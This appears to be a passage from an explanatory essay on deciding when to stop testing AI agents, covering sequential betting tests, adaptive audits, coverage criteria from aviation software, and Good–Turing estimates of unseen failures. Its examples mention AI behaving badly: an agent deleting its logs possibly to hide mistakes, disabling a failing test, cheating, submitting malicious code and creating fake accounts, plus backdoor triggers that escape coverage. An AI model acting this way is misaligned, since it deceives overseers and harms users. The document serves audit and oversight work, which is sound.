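If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. If a bad agent gave the bettor more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, a bettor who stopped at $20 would have more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a game that is fair or worse. The auditors can therefore check the wealth after every run and sign as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of passing a bad agent.

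With no deletions, the bettor's money reaches $20 after 3,743 runs. Each deletion costs the bettor four fifths of the money, which takes about 2,010 clean runs to earn back.

| Deletions | Runs needed if the auditors fix the size in advance | Runs needed for the bet to reach $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,743 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | about 5,750 |
| 2 | about 6,290 | about 7,770 |
| 3 | about 7,750 | about 9,780 |

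The difference between the columns is how many extra runs the auditors need if they want to be free to stop as soon as the evidence allows. For a flawless record, it is about 750 runs, or 25%. In return, they don't have to choose a row in advance, as they do with the fixed plans.

In the audit with two deletions in 3,000 runs, the bettor would have $0.44 left. The auditors could keep testing without breaking any rule, and would sign off after about 4,770 more clean runs. Their improvised extension was shorter, at 3,300 runs, but it raised the error rate to 8%.

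To refute the claim early, they need a second bettor who wagers that the agent's deletion rate is above 1 in 1,000. If this bettor bets on a rate of 3 in 1,000, each deletion triples the money and each clean run reduces it by about 0.2%. Three deletions in the first 150 runs would refute the claim. If the deletions are spread over 3,000 runs, refuting it takes nine, compared with seven in a fixed test. With two deletions in 3,000 runs, this bettor would have about two cents. Neither account would be close to $20, so the claim would be undecided.

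### Choosing the bet

A bettor who stakes everything on a rate of zero reaches $20 after 2,995 clean runs, exactly as many as the zero-failure formula requires. Checking the results after every run therefore does not in itself increase the number of runs needed. But the first deletion permanently bankrupts this bettor. The auditors need 750 additional runs because their bet lets them continue after a deletion.

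Whether that is worthwhile depends on the agent's true deletion rate. An agent with a rate of 1 in 5,000 has only a 55% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a deletion. A fixed test that passes such an agent at least 95% of the time takes about 9,150 runs and allows four deletions. The bet on 1 in 5,000 is certain to reach $20 eventually against this agent and takes about 6,260 runs on average, so the sequential test needs fewer runs on average for a good agent that occasionally fails.

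It works badly for agents that barely meet the standard. If the true deletion rate is above about 1 in 2,000, there are usually too few clean runs between deletions to recover the losses, and in the long run the money dwindles to almost nothing. An agent that deletes its log in 1 of 1,500 runs is within the tolerable rate but has only about a 30% chance of ever passing. With a bet on 1 in 2,000, each deletion would only halve the money, but an agent that never deletes its log would need almost 6,000 runs to pass.

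Auditors who don't know what rate to expect can split the dollar among several bets. If they put 50 cents on a rate of zero and 50 cents on 1 in 5,000, they reach $20 after about 3,270 clean runs, and if a deletion occurs, they still have the second bet. Johari and colleagues spread the bet over a whole range of alternatives. In their simulations, getting the width of that range wrong by a factor of ten made tests less than 5% longer, so a rough guess is enough. They also allow a maximum sample size, which an audit's budget could set. If the test reaches that maximum without stopping earlier, the tester reports an inconclusive result.

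### What auditors may change along the way

The guarantee still holds if auditors change the alternative between runs, pause for a month, or hand the work to someone else. Ramdas and Wang prove that a second investigator can take over the first one's wealth, design new experiments based on the results, and multiply the old wealth by the new. If a developer's safety team has 3,000 clean runs and $11, an outside auditor who accepts those runs needs only about 740 more.

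The auditors must still place each bet before they see the run it applies to, and they must count every run. They can't raise the tolerable rate partway through the test, because the winnings so far are evidence against the old rate. They also can't replace a losing account with a fresh dollar without saying so. If they open a second account, they have staked $2 in total and need $40 across both accounts. An outside auditor who inherits $11 should therefore ask whether the developer ran other tests that ended with less.

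Wealth can fall after it reaches $20. If the agent deletes its log in the next run, the bettor is down to $4. The 5% guarantee still holds, since it covers the first time the wealth reaches $20. But Ramdas and Wang point out that the highest wealth ever reached exaggerates the evidence, just as judging a company by its highest-ever value would exaggerate its worth. Auditors who continue testing should also report the current wealth.

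Like the fixed test, the bet supports a claim only about the kinds of runs that the auditors drew from. Auditors can focus on suspicious cases and still estimate an overall rate if they draw cases with known probabilities and weight the results accordingly. For example, if a transcript with warning signs is ten times as likely to be drawn as any other, it counts a tenth as much.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to benchmarks, using historical data to predict which questions a model will get right. A question that the evaluator rarely asks carries a large weight when it does come up, so the bettor has to make small bets to avoid losing everything on it. Concentrating too heavily on a few questions can therefore slow the test down.

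### When the auditor hunts for failures

Red-teamers usually look for the situations in which a model is worst, rather than an average rate, and they choose each test after seeing the last one. They often use 10 to 50 hand-picked cases. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out which conclusions such a search can support.

Here, a failure mode is a subgroup that makes up at least a fraction ε of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a threshold q. In each round, the auditor picks a subgroup that looks weak, draws a random case from it and scores the system's answer. The auditor can pick subgroups by any method, including intuition.

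Zhou and colleagues use these results to test two hypotheses. The null hypothesis about the model is that no failure mode exists, so every sizable subgroup scores at least q. The auditor bets against it by predicting that the model will do badly on the chosen cases. If the auditor's wealth reaches 1/α, this shows that a failure mode exists.

The auditor's null hypothesis is that this particular auditor will find a failure mode, meaning that within a budget of m cases the auditor will start choosing only failing subgroups and will continue to do so. To reject it, the auditor opens a separate account at case m and bets that the chosen cases will go well. If that account reaches 1/α, the system has passed the audit. If neither account reaches 1/α before the money runs out, the result is inconclusive. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so the auditor can run both tests at 5% without correcting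 for multiple testing.

Rejecting the auditor's hypothesis doesn't show that the system has no failure mode, because the auditor may be bad at finding one. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact complements as m grows without limit, but only if the auditor is strong enough that its choices eventually converge on failing subgroups whenever a failure mode exists. Some search algorithms provably do this, such as those that keep sampling at random while they learn to predict the system's score. Nobody has a similar proof for a team of human red-teamers. Even for a strong auditor, the theorem applies only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing at a budget of 40 cases.

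Another of their theorems shows that, before the full budget of m cases is spent, no valid test can pass a model with a probability higher than the test's error level. Suppose the budget is 40 cases and the auditors would like to pass the model at case 30. Their record at that point can be exactly the same whether they will discover a failing subgroup at case 40 or never discover anything. A rule that often passes the model at case 30 when there is nothing to find would therefore pass it just as often when the auditors were ten cases away from finding the subgroup. Auditors searching for failures can fail a model at any time, but they cannot usefully pass one until they have spent the whole budget.

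The log-deletion bet has no such waiting period, because its claim is about a fixed population of runs, not what the auditor will find later. Because of the waiting period, a developer might also want to keep m low. Zhou and colleagues advise a larger m for high-risk uses and for rarer failures. To protect typical users, they suggest setting m to the number of cases such a user might try. Whoever sets the tolerable rate should probably also set m before the audit begins.

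### How well hunting worked

Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. They simulated right and wrong answers instead of using a real model's, so that they knew where the failures were. In the flawed versions the simulated system was bad at chemistry, with accuracy of 25% to 40% in the worst version and 60% to 77% in the mildest. The threshold was 85%, a failure mode had to cover at least 5% of questions, and an audit could use at most 250 cases. They repeated each setting 100 times.

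The adaptive auditor was a group of small neural networks that learned from each result to predict where the system would fail next. It found the failures substantially faster than auditors that sampled evenly across subjects or fixed their sampling plan after 30 practice questions. The best version also adjusted its bets to the observed failure rate and saved some money for later bets in case it needed time to find the weak spot.

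The weaker auditors often passed flawed systems. Zhou and colleagues note that these verdicts are mathematically correct, since the systems did pass those audits, but that readers could mistake them for evidence of robustness. When a system had no flaw, every method passed it at a high rate, and the better auditors needed considerably more cases to do so.

An auditor who knew the flaw in advance needed only 15 to 25 cases. So few can be enough because, against a threshold of 85%, a bettor who expects 40% accuracy multiplies the money by 0.60/0.15 = 4 with every wrong answer. Three wrong answers in a row turn $1 into $64. Passing takes longer, since even a bettor who stakes everything on correct answers needs 19 of them in a row, counted from case m.

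The second experiment used a real system, a language model that extracts social information such as housing problems from medical notes. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model's output matched their annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% between categories and was below the 83% threshold in 11 of them. In 40 repetitions of up to 400 cases each, the adaptive auditor shifted its testing toward the weak categories without being told which ones they were. It again needed fewer cases than the fixed plans, and only an auditor given some of the weak categories in advance did better.

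Both experiments concern failures that are common within their subgroup. For rare failures, the savings apply mainly to refuting a claim. Suppose the log-deletion auditors suspect that a nearly full disk triggers the deletions, and the agent does delete its log in 1 of 15 such runs. They test only runs with a nearly full disk, and bet on a rate of 1 in 20 against the limit of 1 in 1,000. Each deletion multiplies their money by 50 and each clean run reduces it by about 5%, so one deletion in the first 18 runs or so refutes the claim that the agent is safe in every sizable subgroup. The two deletions that made them suspicious don't count, because they happened before the auditors chose the bet.

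Passing the agent under the same limit would still take at least 2,995 clean runs after case m. The definition of "sizable" also matters. Full disks occurred in 1% of the test runs but in a fifth of customers' runs, so with ε at 5% they count as a sizable subgroup only if the auditors measure size by actual use. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that when auditors write their own test cases, the audit applies to the auditors' version of the population, which may differ from the real one.

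### Testing whether an update changed the behavior

Developers often modify a model after an audit, and repeating the whole audit for each update would be expensive. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to check whether the new version still behaves like the old one. Both versions get the same prompts, and each answer is scored, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier results, bets on how the two sets of scores will differ. Its wealth is unlikely to grow large unless they really do differ, so the test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. The test needs no access to the model's internals.

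Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and larger changes sooner. When they compared a model with itself, the test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

An auditor may not care about tiny changes, so the test includes a tolerance. The researchers set it, for example, to the difference caused by changing only the sampling settings. At this strict tolerance, the test flagged all five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained further on unrelated tasks. These versions had become more toxic, though nobody had intended it. With a much looser tolerance, it flagged none of them.

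In this test, alpha limits false alarms. The null hypothesis is that nothing important has changed, so an update that sets off no alarm may be harmless, or the test may have been too short to detect the harm. Auditors who want to extend a certificate to a new version need the opposite null hypothesis, that the failure rate is now too high, so that the developer has to collect evidence against it. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed to catch isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger. The test also requires a reliable way to score the behavior, which doesn't yet exist for deception.

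Later work reduces the amount of scoring needed. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) starts with a prediction for every prompt and obtains true labels for only some of them. Each label corrects the average prediction, with more weight if the prompt was unlikely to be chosen. The auditors can use all the labels so far to choose the next prompt and the next bet, and the test remains valid whenever they stop. If the predictions are good, the corrections are small and the auditors need fewer labels to reach a decision.

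Auditors usually worry about more than one behavior. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends betting to many streams of results at once. A simple approach is to split the dollar equally among the streams and raise an alarm when the total reaches $20. If only one of ten streams is bad, the bet on it must grow almost 200-fold, from 10 cents to nearly $20. Betting can also continue after release. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats a deployed system's errors as a game of this kind, in which errors above the permitted level accumulate as evidence that the system is no longer within its limit.

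### The same wealth under different causes

A sequential test can establish how often an unexplained behavior occurs under a stated way of sampling, but not what causes it. The bettor's $0.44 after 3,000 runs depends only on the number of clean runs and the number of deletions. It would be the same whether the agent deleted its log to free up disk space or to hide a mistake. A customer might accept a low rate of deletions that free up disk space, but would have good reason to worry about deletions that hide mistakes, since an agent that hides mistakes may do so in other ways that the auditors didn't count.

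More runs can't distinguish between these explanations if both predict the same frequency. For the same reason, more runs couldn't show why Mythos 5.1 attacked so much less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations.

Auditors can make some progress by turning an explanation into a prediction about how often the behavior will occur. If they fill the disk in a randomly chosen half of the runs and the agent deletes its log almost exclusively in that half, they have good evidence that a full disk triggers the deletion. The random assignment supports that conclusion, and they use the bet only to decide when they have enough runs. They still wouldn't know why a full disk has this effect, or whether running out of memory would have it too.

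## Coverage criteria: when software testing counts as complete

Nobody has tested the coding agent in many situations, such as running out of memory, and more runs of the same tasks won't fill that gap. Software engineers have long found what their tests miss by choosing a coverage criterion, such as running every line of code, and measuring how fully the tests meet it. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes coverage as a criterion for when to stop testing. It adds that aviation relies on coverage partly because statistical quality control, which works well for physical devices, doesn't work for software.

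### Statements, decisions and conditions

Suppose that ordinary software around the coding agent decides who may delete a log. It allows a deletion if the request comes from an administrator (A) and either the log is more than a month old (B) or the disk is nearly full (C):

A and (B or C)

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement in the program at least once. Suppose a program checks that the user is an administrator and the log is old before deleting the log. One test in which an administrator deletes an old log runs both the check and the deletion. But that test would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", which would let anyone delete an old log.

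Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. The engineers can meet this requirement by adding a test in which a non-administrator tries to delete the same log. Both tests would still pass if the program checked only whether the user was an administrator and ignored the log's age and the disk.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough here:

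| Test | A: administrator | B: old log | C: disk nearly full | Deletion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome independently of the other conditions. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C.

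A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference is small for three conditions, but Hayhurst and colleagues report that airborne software has contained decisions with more than 36. With 36 conditions, testing every combination at 100 tests per second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests.

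Because it uses fewer tests, MC/DC can miss mistakes. If the programmer had written "B or C, but not both", all four tests in the table would still pass, but the program would wrongly refuse an administrator who wanted to delete an old log from a nearly full disk.

### An explanation for every gap

DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, sets stricter coverage requirements for software whose failure would do more harm. Hayhurst and colleagues describe the rules in its predecessor, DO-178B, and DO-178C keeps them. Levels A to C require statement coverage, levels A and B also require decision coverage, and only level A, for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, requires MC/DC.

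The order of the work matters as much as the criterion. Engineers first derive tests from the software's requirements and check that every requirement has tests, and only then measure which code those tests ran. They must not raise coverage by reading the code and writing tests to match it. People who do that tend to accept whatever the code does as correct, and they can't discover a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement.

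If the tests derived from requirements leave some code unexecuted, the engineers have to find out why. NASA's *SWE-189*, a handbook page on coverage measurement, gives four possible reasons, each of which requires action:

- **A missing test.** A requirement calls for the code, but nobody tested it.
- **A missing requirement.** The code does something essential that no requirement mentions.
- **Dead code.** No requirement calls for the code, and the software doesn't need it.
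- **Deactivated code.** The code is meant for other configurations of the product, and the engineers may need to make sure that it can't run by accident in this one.

LDRA, which sells testing tools, lists the same remedies for DO-178C: adding or improving tests, changing requirements, removing dead code, or identifying deactivated code.

A coverage percentage alone is a weak rule for deciding when testing is complete, because it doesn't show what the untested code does. If tests run 98% of a program, the other 2% might be a harmless leftover or a function that erases logs. NASA lets its less critical projects agree on a target below 100%, but still expects them to justify any code they leave untested. For safety-critical components, developers must either reach 100% or provide a risk assessment that explains why they can't.

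Investigating a gap in test coverage can reveal a fault even when every test has passed. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is "A and exactly one of B and C", but the programmer has typed B instead of A. All four original tests still give the right answer. The coverage analysis shows that they haven't fully exercised the "exactly one" part of the code, so an engineer writes another test from the requirement. With A true, B false and C true, the answer should be true, but the program returns false.

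The main purpose of measuring coverage is to find unintended functions. Tests derived from requirements can show that the software does what it should, but they may never run code that does something else. If the tests also run all the code, an unintended function is less likely to go unnoticed. Auditors of AI models have the same worry about backdoors and other hidden behavior.

Even for aircraft software, a test coverage score alone isn't enough to support the conclusion drawn from it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate the measured claim, that the tests achieved a specified level of coverage, from the useful claim, that the software contains no unreachable code. Inferring the second from the first requires an argument with its own conditions, for example that the engineers measured coverage on the machine code that runs. Hayhurst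 and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which run every statement in the source code may run 75% or less of the machine code. EASA's *General Acceptable Means of Compliance for Airworthiness of Products, Parts and Appliances* (2021) gives separate guidance on known faults that are still open at approval.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

In *Coverage and its Discontents*, Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) phrase the practical question as "Can I stop testing?" A coverage score can help answer it only if tests with higher coverage also find more faults.

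Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined how coverage relates to test suite effectiveness in five large Java programs, the largest of which had 724,000 lines of code. They built 31,000 test suites by randomly selecting from the developers' own tests, with 1,000 suites at each of several sizes, from 3 tests up to 3,000 where the program had enough. To measure how well a suite finds faults, they used a tool that makes thousands of altered copies of each program, for instance by reversing a condition, and counted how many of them the suite detected.

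Suites with higher coverage detected more alterations. The rank correlation, which is 1 if coverage puts the suites in the right order and 0 if it is no help, was between 0.79 and 0.95. But suites with higher coverage also tend to contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation was generally low to moderate. It fell to roughly zero for the program Joda Time but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI. Stricter criteria were no better than statement coverage at predicting which suites would detect more alterations. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that the MC/DC requirement in aviation may raise costs without necessarily improving quality.

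The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Inozemtseva and Holmes note that their suites rarely reached very high coverage, which is where aviation software is tested and the only place some earlier studies had found a benefit. The suites were also selected at random, so nobody investigated why they had missed some of the code, and the experiment couldn't measure the value of that investigation.

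*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues, 2020) disputes the method of comparing random test suites of a fixed size, because nobody writes tests by drawing a fixed number at random. Developers write a test to exercise something new, which increases both the coverage and the size of the suite, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two explains the faults found. The paper also shows that fixing the size can hide a real relationship. In one example, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect a fault, so a random tenth of the tests will include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. Because nearly every suite of that size finds the fault, the correlation between any measure and fault detection can't exceed 0.56, however good the measure is.

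Chen and colleagues then ran a more realistic comparison on 231 real faults. They added tests one at a time, keeping a test only if it increased coverage, and found more faults than with the same number of random tests. But when they cut test suites that had detected a fault down to just enough tests for full coverage, the smaller suites often missed it.

Coverage seems to be a poor guide to whether to stop testing, though a good one for choosing the next test to write. This is partly because code counts as covered once a test runs it, even if the test doesn't check the result. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), on tests written by language models, adds that an overall score doesn't directly identify which required behaviors remain unchecked. The paper instead gives separate scores for whether tests try boundary values, reach each branch, and check return values and errors.

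### Counting neurons

In 2017, Pei and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks with a system called DeepXplore. A neuron takes in numbers and outputs another number. DeepXplore counted a neuron as covered if its output rose above a chosen threshold for at least one test input, and neuron coverage was the share of neurons covered. Full coverage would show that every neuron had passed the threshold at least once, but not that the network's answers were correct. The score also depends on the threshold. A neuron that peaks at 0.6 counts as covered if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.75.

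Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) recount in *Antidote or Placebo?* that researchers then proposed many refinements, most for networks that classify images. Some counted combinations of neurons within a layer or across layers, and one of the newest criteria measures how the outputs of neurons in a layer vary together. Meanwhile, several critical studies found that some of these criteria were too weakly related to model quality.

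Ren and colleagues then tested old and new criteria on language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5, all small by today's standards. They compared inputs that made a model fail with inputs that merely contained noise. If coverage were sensitive to errors, the first group should have raised it much more, but the difference was only 0.32%. Coverage rose mostly because the inputs were new, whether or not they exposed a fault. Using coverage to guide the search for inputs that fool the model found less than 5% more of them.

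The criteria were better at measuring variety. They correctly reflected how diverse the inputs were in 26 of 33 experimental setups, and how well the inputs covered different categories in 30 of 33. An auditor could use them to notice when 3,000 runs contain little more variety than 30, though reading the list of tasks would often show this with less effort.

### Counting features, behaviors and scenarios

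Sparse autoencoders produce a list of features that are easier to interpret than neurons, since many correspond to a recognizable concept. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly each feature responds to the text in a set of benchmarks, compared with the average feature. They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ten common benchmarks for facts, mathematics, reasoning and bias.

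A few features dominated the coverage, including one for discussions of English Premier League football, while most had little. The benchmarks missed 314 features entirely, about 1% of the total, including some about the AI itself and some about legal concepts. One of the ten least covered features represents the idea that the assistant should keep professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play. A safety auditor would want to know about that gap and might not have found it by reading the benchmarks.

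A full score would mean that the test texts had activated every feature in the autoencoder's dictionary. The model might still behave badly when one of those features is active, or when two features tested separately occur together. The dictionary is also incomplete. Bohacek and colleagues point out that their method can't detect gaps in concepts that the autoencoder doesn't represent, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains that concepts that are absent or very rare in the autoencoder's training data can't be recovered as reliably as common ones. A backdoor's trigger phrase is likely to be very rare, so the dictionary may have no feature for it, and auditors could then reach 100% without ever testing the phrase.

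*Less is Enough* (2026), which uses missing features to generate more varied training data, proves that its measure of feature coverage is exact. The proof works because the measure defines coverage by the autoencoder's own features, so the measure can't show what those features leave out.

High coverage scores can also be easy to get. According to *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), several thousand varied prompts activated more than 99% of the features in some dictionaries for a model's first layer. Coverage was lower in deeper layers, which may contain features that are very rare or never active. An auditor who finds an inactive feature must decide whether a test is missing or the feature is dead. Aviation engineers face the same choice with code that no test has run, but they can check the code against written requirements, and the auditor has none for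 the feature.

Other proposals measure coverage by the behaviors a model is supposed to show. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) split the published behavior guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and had a language model write test prompts for each one. They kept 20 prompts per statement, ran them on 16 models, and used language models to judge whether each answer complied. When each company's own model judged its answers against that company's guidelines, average compliance was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

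Ahmed and colleagues designed their tests to cover every statement, so full coverage is clearly compatible with frequent violations. Even perfect compliance would be modest evidence. Under the zero-failure formula, 20 clean answers out of 20 rule out only violation rates above about 14%, assuming the prompts are a random sample of real use. But the prompts were chosen to vary in how well they tested the statement.

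*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) offers a way to check whether existing tests cover a list of written requirements for software that a language model generated from a prompt. A requirement counts as covered if a language model assigns a test a higher probability when the model's attention is steered toward that requirement. A full score would mean that every requirement has a test that appears to be about it, but someone would still have to check whether the tests are any good.

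For agents, the natural unit of coverage is a scenario. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough, and that practitioners decide project by project. It suggests counting tool-use patterns, action sequences, memory states, ways of delegating work, and side effects on the agent's environment. A full score would mean that the agent had met every listed situation at least once.

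Testing each combination of conditions once is rarely enough when an agent behaves differently from run to run. Suppose the auditors of the coding agent list ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as a nearly full disk or an existing backup. That makes 1,024 combinations. If a fault needs one particular combination and then appears in only 1 of 15 runs, a single pass through all the combinations will miss it 93% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the auditors need 44 runs of each combination, or about 45,000 in total.

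### Why a model's gaps are harder to explain

Aviation's method works because programmers write each piece of code for a reason. When tests leave a line unexecuted, an engineer can ask which requirement it serves and decide what to do from the answer. Training produces a model's weights without linking any of them to a requirement. If a neuron or feature stays inactive during testing, auditors generally can't tell whether they need another test, the specification is incomplete, or the component is useless. They can therefore report the gap but not resolve it as DO-178C requires.

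The equivalent of statement coverage would also reveal few gaps in a conventional language model. The model uses nearly all of its weights for every input, so one prompt gives almost complete coverage. Some models send each piece of text through only a few of their many parts, called experts, and auditors could check that every expert had been used. But the experts have no individual requirements either. MC/DC has no direct equivalent, because it needs conditions that are either true or false, and a network mostly combines continuously varying numbers.

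Finally, a language model's inputs don't fall into agreed groups. The log-deletion rule treats all administrators with an old log and plenty of disk space alike, so one test can stand for all of them. But a small change of wording can matter a great deal to how a language model behaves, as when one added line made Fable 5.2 cheat much less often. Both versions of that task might well have been a single entry in a list of scenarios, and a tester who used only the version with the line would have got a misleadingly good result.

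These objections don't apply to the ordinary software around the model. If the company protects the agent's log with a permission system, engineers can derive tests from the system's requirements, measure MC/DC and account for every line that the tests miss. This is another reason to make safety depend on such software where possible.

### Covering a written specification or hazard list

Auditors could reply that DO-178C starts from requirements, and that a behavior specification or a list of hazards can serve as the requirements for a model. They can then check that every item has tests, and ask for an explanation when an item has none, without having to trace the weights to anything.

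A hazard list can help auditors find gaps in their tests. None of the coding agent's test projects had backups, so the tests couldn't show whether the agent would overwrite them. If the auditors had written "overwrites backups" on a hazard list and matched their tests to it, they would have noticed the gap before the first run. This would have taken an afternoon, and no number of additional runs on the same projects would have revealed the gap.

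Three of aviation's explanations carry over fairly well. An item without tests may need some. It may describe something the product can't do in this configuration, such as sending email when the company has switched that tool off, and the auditors should confirm that it is off. Or a test may show that the list is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues found such a case in OpenAI's guidelines, which required the model to try to prevent imminent harm but to offer only generic advice and a disclaimer. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. The guideline's wording was at fault, but someone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the models ignored emergencies.

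However, a specification replaces only the first half of the aviation method. Engineers also measure code coverage because requirements can't reveal functions that nobody intended, and no equivalent check exists for a model. A hazard list contains only what its writers thought of. Before AISI's July tests, a list for a cybersecurity agent might have included attacks on outside computers but not fake accounts created to pressure a software maintainer. Full coverage of a list supports the claim that the auditors tested for every hazard on it, but they need a separate estimate of how much behavior falls outside it.

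Coverage therefore works best in a stopping rule as a veto. Auditors shouldn't sign off until every item on the list has either enough runs for its tolerable rate or a written reason for not having them. If an unexplained behavior matches no item, as the log deletions would have if nobody had listed them, auditors should add it to the list and look for related hazards missing from it. A complete list removes one objection to signing off, but each item still needs a suitable error level and tests that are similar enough to actual use.

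## Estimating what the audit has missed

Auditors can use the audit's own record to estimate how much their hazard list and tests have missed. They can check whether new kinds of failure were still turning up near the end, whether some runs came close to a failure that never happened, and whether they overlooked flaws that a colleague planted to test them.

### Kinds of failure that appeared only once

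Suppose the auditors of the coding agent sort every failure in their 3,000 runs into kinds. The log deletions are one kind, which they saw twice. Six other kinds appeared only once, each in a different run. In one of those runs, for instance, the agent switched off a failing test instead of fixing the fault. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs:

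6 / 3,000 = 0.002

This works because the next run is much like a run picked at random from the 3,000 and compared with the rest. Exactly six of the 3,000 runs show a failure that no other run shows, so the chance of picking one of them is 6 in 3,000. The next run would be compared with 3,000 runs instead of 2,999, so its chance of showing a new failure is nearly the same. The log deletions don't count because they appeared in two runs, so if the auditors picked one, the other would still show a deletion.

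At a million runs a day, an estimate of 0.002 means that about 2,000 runs a day would show a kind of failure the audit didn't find. The estimate doesn't distinguish between two kinds that each occur in 1 in 1,000 runs and 2,000 kinds that each occur in 1 in a million, and it doesn't measure how serious the failures are.

The estimate can be too low. If every kind of failure had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, even though 3,000 runs have about a 14% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1 of 1,500. The estimate also depends on how the auditors sort failures. If they put everything under "damaged the customer's files", few kinds will appear only once, which lowers the estimate. A more useful rule is to treat two failures as the same kind if the same fix would prevent both.

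I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) discusses its use in beta testing, where developers must decide after each round whether to release the software or test again.

### Deciding when to stop fuzzing

In fuzzing, a tool tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares this to an ecologist sampling insects in a rain forest. Each input is an insect, and its species is, for example, the path it takes through the program. Testers had mostly relied on experience and guesswork to decide when to end a fuzzing campaign. With the Good–Turing estimate, they can stop when the estimated chance that the next input belongs to a new species falls below a limit such as 1 in 100 million. If the tool can recognize vulnerabilities, the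 chance that the next input exposes a new one is at most the chance that it belongs to a new species.

Böhme tested the estimate on six open-source programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimate was reasonably accurate and improved as inputs accumulated. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that certification companies set a threshold for each level of allowed risk. The guarantee would cover only attackers with no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor, because the estimate describes what the same search would find next.

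Most estimates of this kind assume independent inputs, but many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variations of them. The chance of finding a particular bug therefore rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that ordinary estimators substantially underestimate the risk in this case. An engineer who trusts them may stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. The paper introduces estimators that address this bias. Red-teamers create the same problem when they follow up on promising prompts, because they got their early results before they knew where to look.

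The estimate can also be too high if one run reveals many related things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th run enters a rarely visited part of a program. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 0.03. On real programs, testers who relied on the ordinary estimate would waste about seven times as much testing time before stopping.

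AI agents produce such clusters too. In AISI's worst run, one agent submitted malicious code and created fake accounts. If three of the coding agent's six once-seen failures had occurred in the same run, the six would be spread over only four runs, and the corrected estimate would be 0.0013.

### Betting that new failures have become rare

Auditors who check the Good–Turing estimate after every run and stop when it looks low have the same problem as those who keep checking a p-value. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) solve this with a bet that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a limit. The bettor wins a little after each run with no new kind of failure and loses much more after a run with one.

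In the log-deletion bet, the agent's deletion rate stayed constant. Here the chance of seeing a new kind of failure can only fall during the test, because each kind is new only once. So if the bettor makes enough money, the auditors can conclude that the chance is now below the limit, with the usual 5% risk of error. But nearly every failure is new at the start, so a bettor who begins immediately may lose almost everything. Li and colleagues therefore divide the money among many bets that begin at different times.

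Suppose the coding agent's auditors start betting only after their first 3,000 runs. They begin with $1 and bet that fewer than 1 in 100 runs will show a new kind of failure, sizing the bet so that they lose about half their money each time one appears. If none appears, they reach $20 after 601 more runs. Each new kind of failure adds about 137 runs to that total.

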